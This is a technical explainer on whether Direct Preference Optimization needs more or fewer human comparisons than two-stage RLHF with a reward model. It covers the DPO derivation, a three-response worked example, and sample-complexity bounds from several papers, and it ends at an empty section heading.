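# Sample efficiency of learning policies directly from preferences, without a reward model

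## Two ways to learn a policy from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give responses people prefer. Developers start from a model that can already predict text and imitate example answers. They show people pairs of responses, ask which one in each pair they prefer, and train the model further on those judgements. Every judgement takes someone's time, so it matters how many a method needs.

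In two-stage RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, which scores responses to prompts, and then optimise the language model against those scores. A direct method fits the language model to the comparisons in one step, without a reward model. The standard direct method is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that DPO came out when many groups were struggling to build open replications of the two-stage pipeline, and that open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made it popular within the year.

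DPO is plainly simpler, but researchers disagree about whether it makes good use of its comparisons. Some hold that skipping the reward model does not reduce sample efficiency. Others hold that a reward is easier to learn than a policy, so the two-stage route needs fewer comparisons. A third group thinks the source of the responses matters more than either. All three positions rely on the same small amount of mathematics.

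### The data and the objective

The language model being trained is a policy $\pi$, which gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Each data item has a prompt, two responses and a mark on the preferred one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology with a new date, while the other tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, one of the datasets Rafailov and colleagues used, holds 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair.

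To learn from these marks, both routes need an assumption about where they come from. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It posits a true reward $r^\star(x,y)$ that nobody observes, and makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the reward difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^\star(x,y_1) - r^\star(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

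A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. The formula depends only on differences, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward.

The assumption can fail even when every labeler is consistent. Zeng and colleagues describe three people who each rank three answers consistently, but whose pooled judgements go in a circle: the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two times in three. No single reward fits these judgements, which is a problem for both routes because DPO in its usual form relies on Bradley-Terry just as much as the reward model does.

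The second ingredient is the goal. Developers want high reward, but they also want the policy to stay near a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r^\star(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

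The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, a learned reward replaces $r^\star$. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty then keeps the policy near the responses on which the learned reward is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

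### Reward first, then policy

In the first stage of two-stage RLHF, developers choose the reward function $r_\phi$ that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is logistic regression on reward differences. The reward network often starts as a copy of the reference model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

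Developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. They draw prompts, sample responses from the current policy, score them, and adjust the policy towards the responses with higher scores after subtracting the penalty. Then they sample again from the adjusted policy. Responses sampled from the policy during its own training are called on-policy responses. Sampling is necessary because there are too many possible texts to sum over, and because text consists of discrete tokens, so developers can't simply differentiate the reward through the response. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

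This second stage uses no new human judgments. The frozen reward model can score as many new responses as the developers generate, including responses to prompts for which they never collected a comparison.

### The derivation of DPO

DPO starts from the observation that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Take a single prompt and any reward $r$. Moving the penalty inside the expectation and factoring out $-\beta$ gives

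$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(x,y)}\right], \qquad g(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $g$, except that $g$ does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum repairs that:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

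With this substitution the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^\star$, so $\pi^\star$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and then rescaled.

The formula is not much use for computing $\pi^\star$, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. But it also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

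$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. When one reward is subtracted from another the term cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

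The preference probabilities now depend on the best policy and the reference policy alone. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^\star$ and fit it by maximum likelihood, which gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

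The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by $s_\theta$, the policy's implicit reward. DPO therefore still fits a reward, but expresses it in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The derivation requires $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give every response nonzero probability, since otherwise the logarithms are undefined.

Training on the loss pushes up the probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. Lambert points out that because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, training can reduce the loss while the probability of the preferred response falls, as long as the probability of the other falls faster.

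### One prompt, three responses

Suppose the student's question has only three possible responses: a curt answer (A), an apology (B), and an apology with a new date (C). Let $\beta = 0.5$, and let the true rewards be 0, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 4$, respectively. The reference policy usually gives A.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Reference × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Best policy | Implicit reward of the best policy |
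|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer B to A with probability 2/3, C to B with probability 2/3, and C to A with probability 4/5. We assume the learner knows these three probabilities exactly.

The two-stage route first fits a reward model. The log-odds of B against A are $\ln 2$ and those of C against A are $\ln 4$, so with A fixed at zero the model reproduces the column of true rewards. The policy stage then multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is 1, 4 and 16 for A, B and C. The products sum to $Z = 2.56$, and dividing by $Z$ gives 25%, 50% and 25%. C has the highest reward but ends up no more likely than A, because the reference policy rarely produces it and the penalty discourages moving far from the reference.

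DPO never writes down a reward. It looks for the policy whose implicit reward differences equal the same log-odds. For B and A this requires

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{0.32}{0.64}\, e^{(\ln 2)/0.5} = 2,$$

and the same calculation for C and A gives a ratio of 1. Three probabilities in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1 that sum to one are 25%, 50% and 25%. The implicit rewards in the last column all lie 0.47 below the true ones. That shift is $\beta\log Z$, the term that cancelled.

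If the preferences are known exactly, both routes lead to the same policy, at least in a case this small. With real labels, the learner has only counts. Suppose the labelers compare A with B often enough to settle the odds between them, but compare C with A only ten times, and C wins nine times instead of the expected eight. This is not unusual, since the chance of exactly nine wins is about 27%. The estimated odds of C beating A rise from 4 to 9, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier for C rises from 16 to 81. C's probability goes from 25% to 63%. Both routes make exactly this mistake, because each has one free number per response to fit. One route can need fewer comparisons than the other only if they differ in something that this example holds equal.

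### The terms in which researchers compare the routes

Theoretical work on this question measures how much a mistake like that costs, and under what assumptions more labels remove it.

The suboptimality gap is how much less value the learned policy earns than the best policy. It comes in two versions. With the penalty counted, it is

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star),$$

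an identity that *PoEM* (2026) also lists and that follows from the rewritten objective above (the KL divergence is here an average over prompts). Without the penalty, it is the shortfall in expected reward alone, $\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^\star]$. The two can pull in opposite directions. In the example, the policy that both routes learn from perfect information has a penalised gap of zero, but an unpenalised gap of 0.69, since a policy that always answered C would earn 1.39 where this one earns 0.69. The mistaken policy has a penalised gap of 0.16, which throws away most of the improvement over the reference policy (whose own gap is 0.19). Yet its unpenalised gap is only 0.34. The labelling error made the policy worse by one measure and better by the other.

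*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by the unpenalised gap, so its results include an extra term for the effect of the penalty. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes the penalty in the gap itself, so numbers from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that brings the gap below a given size $\varepsilon$ with high probability:

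$$n(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,n : \text{gap}(\hat\pi_n) \le \varepsilon \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta\,\},$$

where $\hat\pi_n$ is the policy learned from $n$ comparisons and $\delta$ is a small tolerated chance of failure. What theorists usually prove is how $n$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), for instance, gives a rate of order $1/\varepsilon$ for learning the penalised objective from a fixed dataset, so halving the tolerated gap doubles the labels. Under a rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ it would quadruple them.

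Realizability is the assumption that the true reward, or the best policy, is in the class of models that the learner searches:

$$r^\star \in \mathcal{F} \quad\text{for the reward models,}\qquad \pi^\star \in \Pi \quad\text{for the policies.}$$

A table with one free number per response satisfies both, which is why the example came out neatly. Neural networks are not guaranteed to, and the two classes can differ greatly in size. Shi and colleagues cite an early OpenAI system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. A failure of realizability is called misspecification.

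Coverage describes how well the distribution $\mu$ that produced the compared responses includes the responses a policy would give. One way to put a number on it, in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), is the coefficient

$$C(\pi) = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu)} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]},$$

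shown here for one prompt. It equals 1 when the two distributions match and grows when the policy favours responses that the data rarely contain. If the compared responses in the example come from the reference policy, the coefficient is about 1.6 for the best policy and 5 for the policy that always answers C. Single-policy coverage asks for a small coefficient only for the one policy with which the learner is compared, usually the best one. Global coverage asks for it for every policy in the class, so in the example it has to reckon with the 5. Nika and colleagues measure something similar through the features of the compared responses rather than their probabilities.

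In the extreme case, a response never appears in any comparison. If labelers only compare responses A and B, the DPO loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but does not constrain the probability of a third response, C. A reward model trained on these comparisons also gets no data on C, but it still assigns C a score, and the policy stage combines that score with the small probability that the reference policy gives C.

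Bounded rewards, finally, means that the true rewards of two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than a fixed reward range:

$$|r^\star(x,y) - r^\star(x,y')| \le R_{\max}.$$

In the example, $R_{\max}$ is 1.39, so no comparison is more lopsided than four to one. Nika and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, while Shi and colleagues keep $R_{\max}$ explicit in one of their results. A large reward range allows comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain, and their labels carry little information about the size of the reward difference.

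### Reward model, on-policy responses, fresh labels

DPO and two-stage RLHF differ in whether they use a separate reward model. They can also differ in whether training uses on-policy responses and whether anyone collects fresh labels, meaning new preference judgements made during training. Any of these three can change without the others, but arguments about the two methods often treat the reward model as the only difference.

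| Procedure | Explicit reward model | On-policy responses | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | no | no | no |
| Best of N: sample from the reference policy, keep the top score | yes | no | no |
| Two-stage RLHF | yes | yes | no |
| Online DPO | no | yes | yes |
| Two-stage RLHF with repeated rounds of labelling | yes | yes | yes |

Rafailov and colleagues use best of N as a baseline in their experiments. It draws, say, 128 responses from the starting model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, without training the policy against that reward model. Online DPO, the variant that Shi and colleagues analyse, keeps the same loss but samples pairs from the current policy and collects new preferences for them. Lambert likewise presents DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers within a longer loop of feedback rounds. A developer can also combine the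 two approaches by using a frozen reward model to rank pairs of on-policy responses, then training on those rankings with the DPO loss, which requires no new labels.

Only the last column adds to the number of comparisons. A reward model scores new responses using what it learned from the old labels, so its scores add no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) argues that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and that on-policy sampling cannot create any. This makes it surprising that the two-stage route ever does better from the same labels. The paper's explanation is that some rewards are simpler to learn than the policies that maximise them.

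Comparing DPO on a fixed dataset with two-stage RLHF changes the first two columns at once. If the two-stage model does better, the cause could be the reward model, the on-policy responses, or the combination, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Comparing DPO with online DPO has a similar flaw, because the online version also gets more labels, on pairs that its own policy selected. The choice of pairs has a separate effect. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats it as its own design problem, which arises whether or not a reward model follows.

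## The case that skipping the reward model loses nothing

If a policy trained on a reward model's scores performs well, the comparisons used to train that model already contained the necessary information, so a method that learns from them directly could in principle find the same policy. The view that direct methods lose nothing starts from this argument.

The best-known support for this case is Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of DPO, but others were doing similar work. Nika and colleagues count An and colleagues' *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) among the direct methods. Shi and colleagues place both DPO and two-stage RLHF in the older field of preference-based policy learning, citing a 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues.

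### The data processing inequality

The argument rests on a theorem of information theory. Treat the true reward $r^\star$ as an unknown random quantity, and let $I(A;B)$, the mutual information, measure how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. In two-stage RLHF, the comparisons $\mathcal{D}$ depend on the true reward, the learned reward $\hat r$ depends on the comparisons, and the policy $\hat\pi$ depends on the learned reward:

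$$r^\star \to \mathcal{D} \to \hat r \to \hat\pi, \qquad I(r^\star;\mathcal{D}) \;\ge\; I(r^\star;\hat r) \;\ge\; I(r^\star;\hat\pi).$$

Information about $r^\star$ can be lost at each arrow but not gained. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit. The labels on the 170,000 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset therefore carry at most 170,000 bits, however many new responses the reward model goes on to score.

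The same reasoning applies to on-policy sampling. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that someone with a reward model could, in theory, compute the best policy without sampling, by working backwards from complete responses to their first words.

However, the inequality only limits what any method can learn. It does not show that DPO reaches that limit, since DPO's policy is also computed from the data and can lose information. Losing information doesn't always hurt, either. If someone tosses a coin a thousand times and records only the number of heads, they lose the order of the tosses, but the order has no bearing on the coin's bias, and the total is easier to work with. A reward model could be a summary of this kind.

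The inequality also assumes that the reward model learns only from these comparisons. A reward model that starts from a larger pretrained network, or also trains on another group's labels, brings in outside information. Any resulting improvement would be a reason to use more data or a better starting point, which a direct method might also be able to use.

### When both routes return the same policy

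*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* goes further and proves that, under certain conditions, the two routes produce the same policy from the same dataset. The simpler version of the theorem omits the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$, which favours policies that spread probability over many responses. The direct method then uses $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as its reward and fits it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.

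The main condition is that the reward models and the policies match exactly. If $\Pi$ is the class of policies, the class of reward models must be

$$\mathcal{R}(\Pi) = \{\, r(x,y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) \;:\; \pi\in\Pi \,\}.$$

The proof is short. The reward model and the direct method minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, $\hat r(x,y) = \log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. The policy stage then maximises

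$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

This is never positive and reaches zero only at $\pi = \hat\pi$. Since $\hat\pi$ belongs to $\Pi$, the policy stage returns $\hat\pi$, and so it only undoes the logarithm.

The second theorem adds back the reference policy and sets $\beta = 1$. DPO now subtracts $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the log-probabilities, so its best-fitting policy over all possible policies is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\hat\pi$. The policy stage of two-stage RLHF multiplies the reference policy by $e^{\hat r}$, which equals $\hat\pi$, so it gives the same product.

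In the earlier example with three responses, the rewards 0, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 4$ are, up to a constant, the log-probabilities of a policy with the proportions 1 : 2 : 4. Multiplying these proportions by the reference probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 gives 0.64, 0.64 and 0.16, or 44%, 44% and 11% after rescaling. The result is the same whether the factors 1, 2 and 4 came from a reward model or from a policy.

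The theorems need all of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Both routes fit the same comparisons with the same logistic loss | Extra labels, or a different preference model, on one side |
| The reward class consists of the log-probabilities of the policy class | A smaller reward model, or one with a different structure |
| The learner solves every optimisation problem exactly | Early stopping and the approximations in PPO |
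| Each problem has a single optimum | Responses that the comparisons leave undetermined |
| The penalty has weight 1 | Other values of $\beta$, unless the learner rescales the reward |
| With a reference policy, the policy class contains the best fit over all policies, both with and without the reference term | Policy classes too small to hold the product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\hat\pi$ |

The assumptions in the table don't include a large dataset, good coverage, or labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theorems don't need these because they compare two fits to the same data, not either fit with the truth.

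Shi and colleagues match the classes slightly differently. Their reward class consists of the policies' implicit rewards, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. This works for any $\beta$ and needs no separate condition on the product. They prove that with unlimited data both routes earn the same penalised value, even if the classes contain neither the true reward nor the best policy. The short proof above also applies to their version and works for finite datasets.

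Uniqueness is one of the conditions that are harder to meet than they look, since comparisons of A and B alone leave the probability of C undetermined. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes that without a unique optimum, the argument applies to sets, so both routes have the same set of optimal policies. But each training procedure produces only one policy, and the two can pick different members of that set. When the comparisons have poor coverage, the set is large, and the theorem gives little assurance about the resulting policy.

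The assumption of exact optimisation has a similar problem. In most preference datasets each pair has one label. A network flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly can always reduce the logistic loss further by widening the margins, so the loss never reaches a minimum. Developers stop training while the loss is still well above zero, and where they stop depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the starting network. All three can differ between a reward model and a policy, even if the two classes match.

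The classes do not quite match in practice either. Starting both models from the same network makes the classes similar in size, but a reward model scores a complete response at once. A policy's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and each term must come from a proper distribution over next tokens.

A related theorem in the same paper concerns SPIN, a method that trains on demonstrations instead of comparisons. SPIN treats the human-written response as preferred and a response sampled from the current policy as rejected. Replacing its logistic loss with a linear one makes the expected update equal to that of ordinary imitation training, with no condition on the classes. The sampled responses contribute only an estimate of the change in the policy's total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. In this case, on-policy sampling adds computation without changing the average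 update.

### Bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies

The equivalence theorems show when the two policies coincide, but not how good the policy is after $n$ comparisons. Nika and colleagues address that question in a simpler setting with finitely many prompts and responses. They describe each prompt and response by lists of numbers called features, and use

$$r_\omega(x,y) = \omega^\top\phi(x,y), \qquad \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y)\big).$$

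The reward is linear in its features $\phi$, with a parameter vector $\omega$ of $d_R$ entries. The policy is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are linear in the features $\psi$ up to a constant for each prompt, and its parameter vector $\theta$ has $d_P$ entries. The true reward is linear, the reference policy is log-linear, and the policy features are rich enough to reproduce the reward features. The learner solves every optimisation problem exactly.

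Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on the unpenalised suboptimality gap are

$$\text{two-stage RLHF: } b_\beta + \Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } b_\beta + \Lambda_P\,\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

The term $b_\beta$ is the difference between the unpenalised and the penalised gap. It depends on the learned policy, so it may differ between the two routes, and more comparisons do not in general remove it for a fixed $\beta$. The factors $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ measure coverage and are large when the compared responses hardly differ along some direction in feature space.

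The dimensions count the unknowns that the labels have to determine. With $d$ unknowns and $n$ labels, the squared error in the fitted reward is of order $d/n$, so the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The two-stage bound is proportional to this error.

DPO's bound has a different shape because it depends on the square of an error, and $\beta$ enters because DPO estimates $\theta$ while the labels depend on $\beta\theta$. An error in the reward therefore becomes an error $1/\beta$ times as large in $\theta$. The penalised gap is about $\beta$ times the squared error in $\theta$, which gives

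$$\beta\cdot\frac{1}{\beta^2}\cdot\frac{d_P}{n} = \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

For an illustration, let both dimensions be 100 and $\beta$ be 0.1, with the coverage factors set to one and $b_\beta$ left out.

| Comparisons | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The two-stage bound is smaller up to $n = d/\beta^2$ comparisons, and the DPO bound is smaller beyond that. A weaker penalty raises this threshold, which is a million comparisons at $\beta = 0.01$ and $d = 100$. Nika and colleagues conclude that two-stage RLHF does better on small datasets and that DPO eventually overtakes it.

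They add that $n$ is usually below $d$ for large language models, which would favour the two-stage route. This part of the comparison is weak. With 50 comparisons and 100 dimensions, the expressions give 1.4 and 20, but the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1 and neither number is useful to a developer. The DPO theorem also requires $n$ to exceed a threshold that rises as $\beta$ falls, so it may not apply to such small datasets.

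### One estimator in two notations

The claim that DPO overtakes two-stage RLHF runs into a more basic difficulty. Suppose both routes use the same features, so that $\phi = \psi$, and the reference policy is log-linear with parameter $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the difference in DPO's implicit rewards is

$$\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top\big(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big).$$

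Setting

$$\omega = \beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

turns this into the reward model's difference, $\omega^\top(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l))$. The two losses are the same function, and minimising one minimises the other.

The policy stage preserves the match. The best policy for the reward $\omega^\top\psi$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\theta_{\text{ref}}^\top\psi + \omega^\top\psi/\beta\big) = \exp\big(\theta^\top\psi\big),$$

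which is the policy that DPO found. Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion. For a linear reward and a policy that multiplies the reference by $\exp(\theta^\top\psi)$, they write that the two parameters share the same optimal solution and that there is no difference in sample complexity.

The only remaining difference between the two routes is how they limit the size of the parameters. Nika and colleagues keep $\omega$ within $F$ of zero and $\theta$ within $B$ of zero. The limit on $\theta$ confines the corresponding $\omega$ to a ball of radius $\beta B$ around $-\beta\theta_{\text{ref}}$. If the fitted parameters fall inside both limits, the two routes return the same policy for every $n$, so their gaps are equal.

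DPO and reward-model training also take equivalent gradient descent steps. Nika and colleagues set the DPO learning rate proportional to $1/\beta^2$, and a DPO step with learning rate $c/\beta^2$ changes $\omega$ by exactly as much as a reward-model step with learning rate $c$. With learning rates matched in this way, the two algorithms would produce the same sequence of rewards from matching starting points. The paper's bounds on the remaining optimisation error don't reflect this equivalence. They shrink by a factor of $1-1/n$ per step for the reward model and $1-\beta/n$ for DPO, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO bound takes about ten times as many steps to shrink by the same amount.

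So the table's last row gives 0.01 and 0.001 for what is really the same policy. The figures differ because the proofs use different methods to turn an error in the reward into a loss of value, and because they measure different losses of value.

Take one prompt and let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r^\star(y)$ be the error in the learned reward. Let $w$ be its spread, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. Because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$, the penalised gap satisfies

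$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[e] \;\le\; w.$$

The two-stage proof takes this route and gets a bound proportional to the error. But $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ only differ because of $e$. When the error is small the policies are also close, so the difference between the two expectations is small for two reasons at once. Expanding the KL divergence makes use of this:

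$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\bar\pi}(e) \;\le\; \frac{w^2}{8\beta},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is some policy on the path between the two. The DPO proof uses a bound of this quadratic kind. Neither calculation depends on whether $\hat r$ came from a reward model or from a policy's implicit reward, so whichever bound is smaller applies to both routes.

In the three-response example, a labelling mistake in ten comparisons raised the estimated odds that C beats A from 4 to 9, an error of $\ln(9/4) = 0.81$ in C's reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the linear bound allows a penalised gap of 0.81 and the quadratic bound allows 0.164. The actual gap was 0.159. If the estimated odds had been 6, the error would have been half as large and the gap would have been 0.038, about a quarter as large.

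The other difference is the choice of gap. Nika and colleagues take their lower bound for the two-stage method from a 2023 theorem by Zhu and colleagues about the unpenalised gap. That theorem covers every learner that sees the same comparisons, including DPO, as long as the reference policy does not already reveal the answer. On the hardest problems in this class, no method can bring the loss in expected reward below the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.01 at a million comparisons. DPO's 0.001 is for the penalised gap, and the term $b_\beta$ accounts for the difference.

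That term can be large. In the three-response example, the best penalised policy falls 0.69 short of the highest expected reward, however many comparisons the learner has.

A developer who cares only about reward would have to reduce $\beta$ as the data grow. For DPO, Nika and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. With that choice, DPO's fast term becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ and DPO loses its advantage in $n$. They also suggest that the two-stage route is more flexible, because it can set $\beta$ to zero in the policy stage. DPO can do nearly the same in the linear model, because $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ is itself a fitted reward. A developer can compute it once and then derive the policy for a smaller $\beta$ without refitting.

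In this analysis, Shi and colleagues use the penalised gap because both methods are designed to optimise it and because it avoids a bias that neither can remove.

### Fast rates with a learned reward

If the quadratic bound applies to any learned reward, then methods with an explicit reward model should also achieve DPO's faster rate. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that they can. They observe that earlier analyses of penalised RLHF used techniques from problems without a penalty, and so got the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ sample complexity as without one. They use the curvature that the penalty adds to the objective to obtain $1/\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$.

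Writing their result with $\beta$, and with constants dropped, the number of samples needed for a penalised gap of $\varepsilon$ is

$$n \approx \max\left\{\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\; \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right\}\log N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function in the reward class to a given accuracy. For linear rewards, $\log N$ grows roughly in proportion to the dimension $d$. The coefficient $D$ measures how much two candidate rewards can differ on any single response, relative to their typical difference on responses from the reference policy. $D$ is a form of global coverage because it includes responses that a good policy would never give.

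When $\varepsilon$ is small, the second term dominates. Replacing $\log N$ with $d$ and solving for the gap gives $d/(\beta n)$, the same expression as in DPO's bound. In the running example, with $d = 100$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $D^2 = 100$ (about the best value a reference policy can achieve in a linear model), both terms equal a million samples at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. An explicit reward model therefore has the same guarantee as DPO in the last row of the table.

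Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every algorithm, with or without a reward model:

$$n \gtrsim \min\left\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\; \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

The two terms are equal at $\varepsilon = \beta$. The slow rate applies when $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\beta$, and the fast rate applies when it is smaller. In the illustration, the rate changes at a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, exactly where Nika and colleagues' two expressions cross. Their theorem covers only gaps below 1/256, which excludes this crossing, but the agreement suggests that the two columns of the table are the slow and fast parts of a single curve. If so, both routes would have penalised gaps of about 0.32, 0.10 and 0.001.

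The match is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues' learner collects freshly labelled data in two batches instead of learning from a fixed dataset. Their result depends on these fresh labels to make coverage add to the required number of samples instead of multiplying it. DPO does not have this advantage in Nika and colleagues' analysis. However, the $1/\varepsilon$ rate in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* does hold for a fixed dataset.

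Two later papers add evidence, though neither settles the question for human comparisons. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) considers fixed datasets with noisy numerical rewards and reports that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, extend the $1/\varepsilon$ rate to a penalty that swaps the two policies in the KL divergence. They also prove that the slow rate returns when this penalty is weak, as it does with the usual penalty. The fast rate therefore comes from the penalty and is not specific to DPO.

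### When the reward has fewer dimensions than the policy

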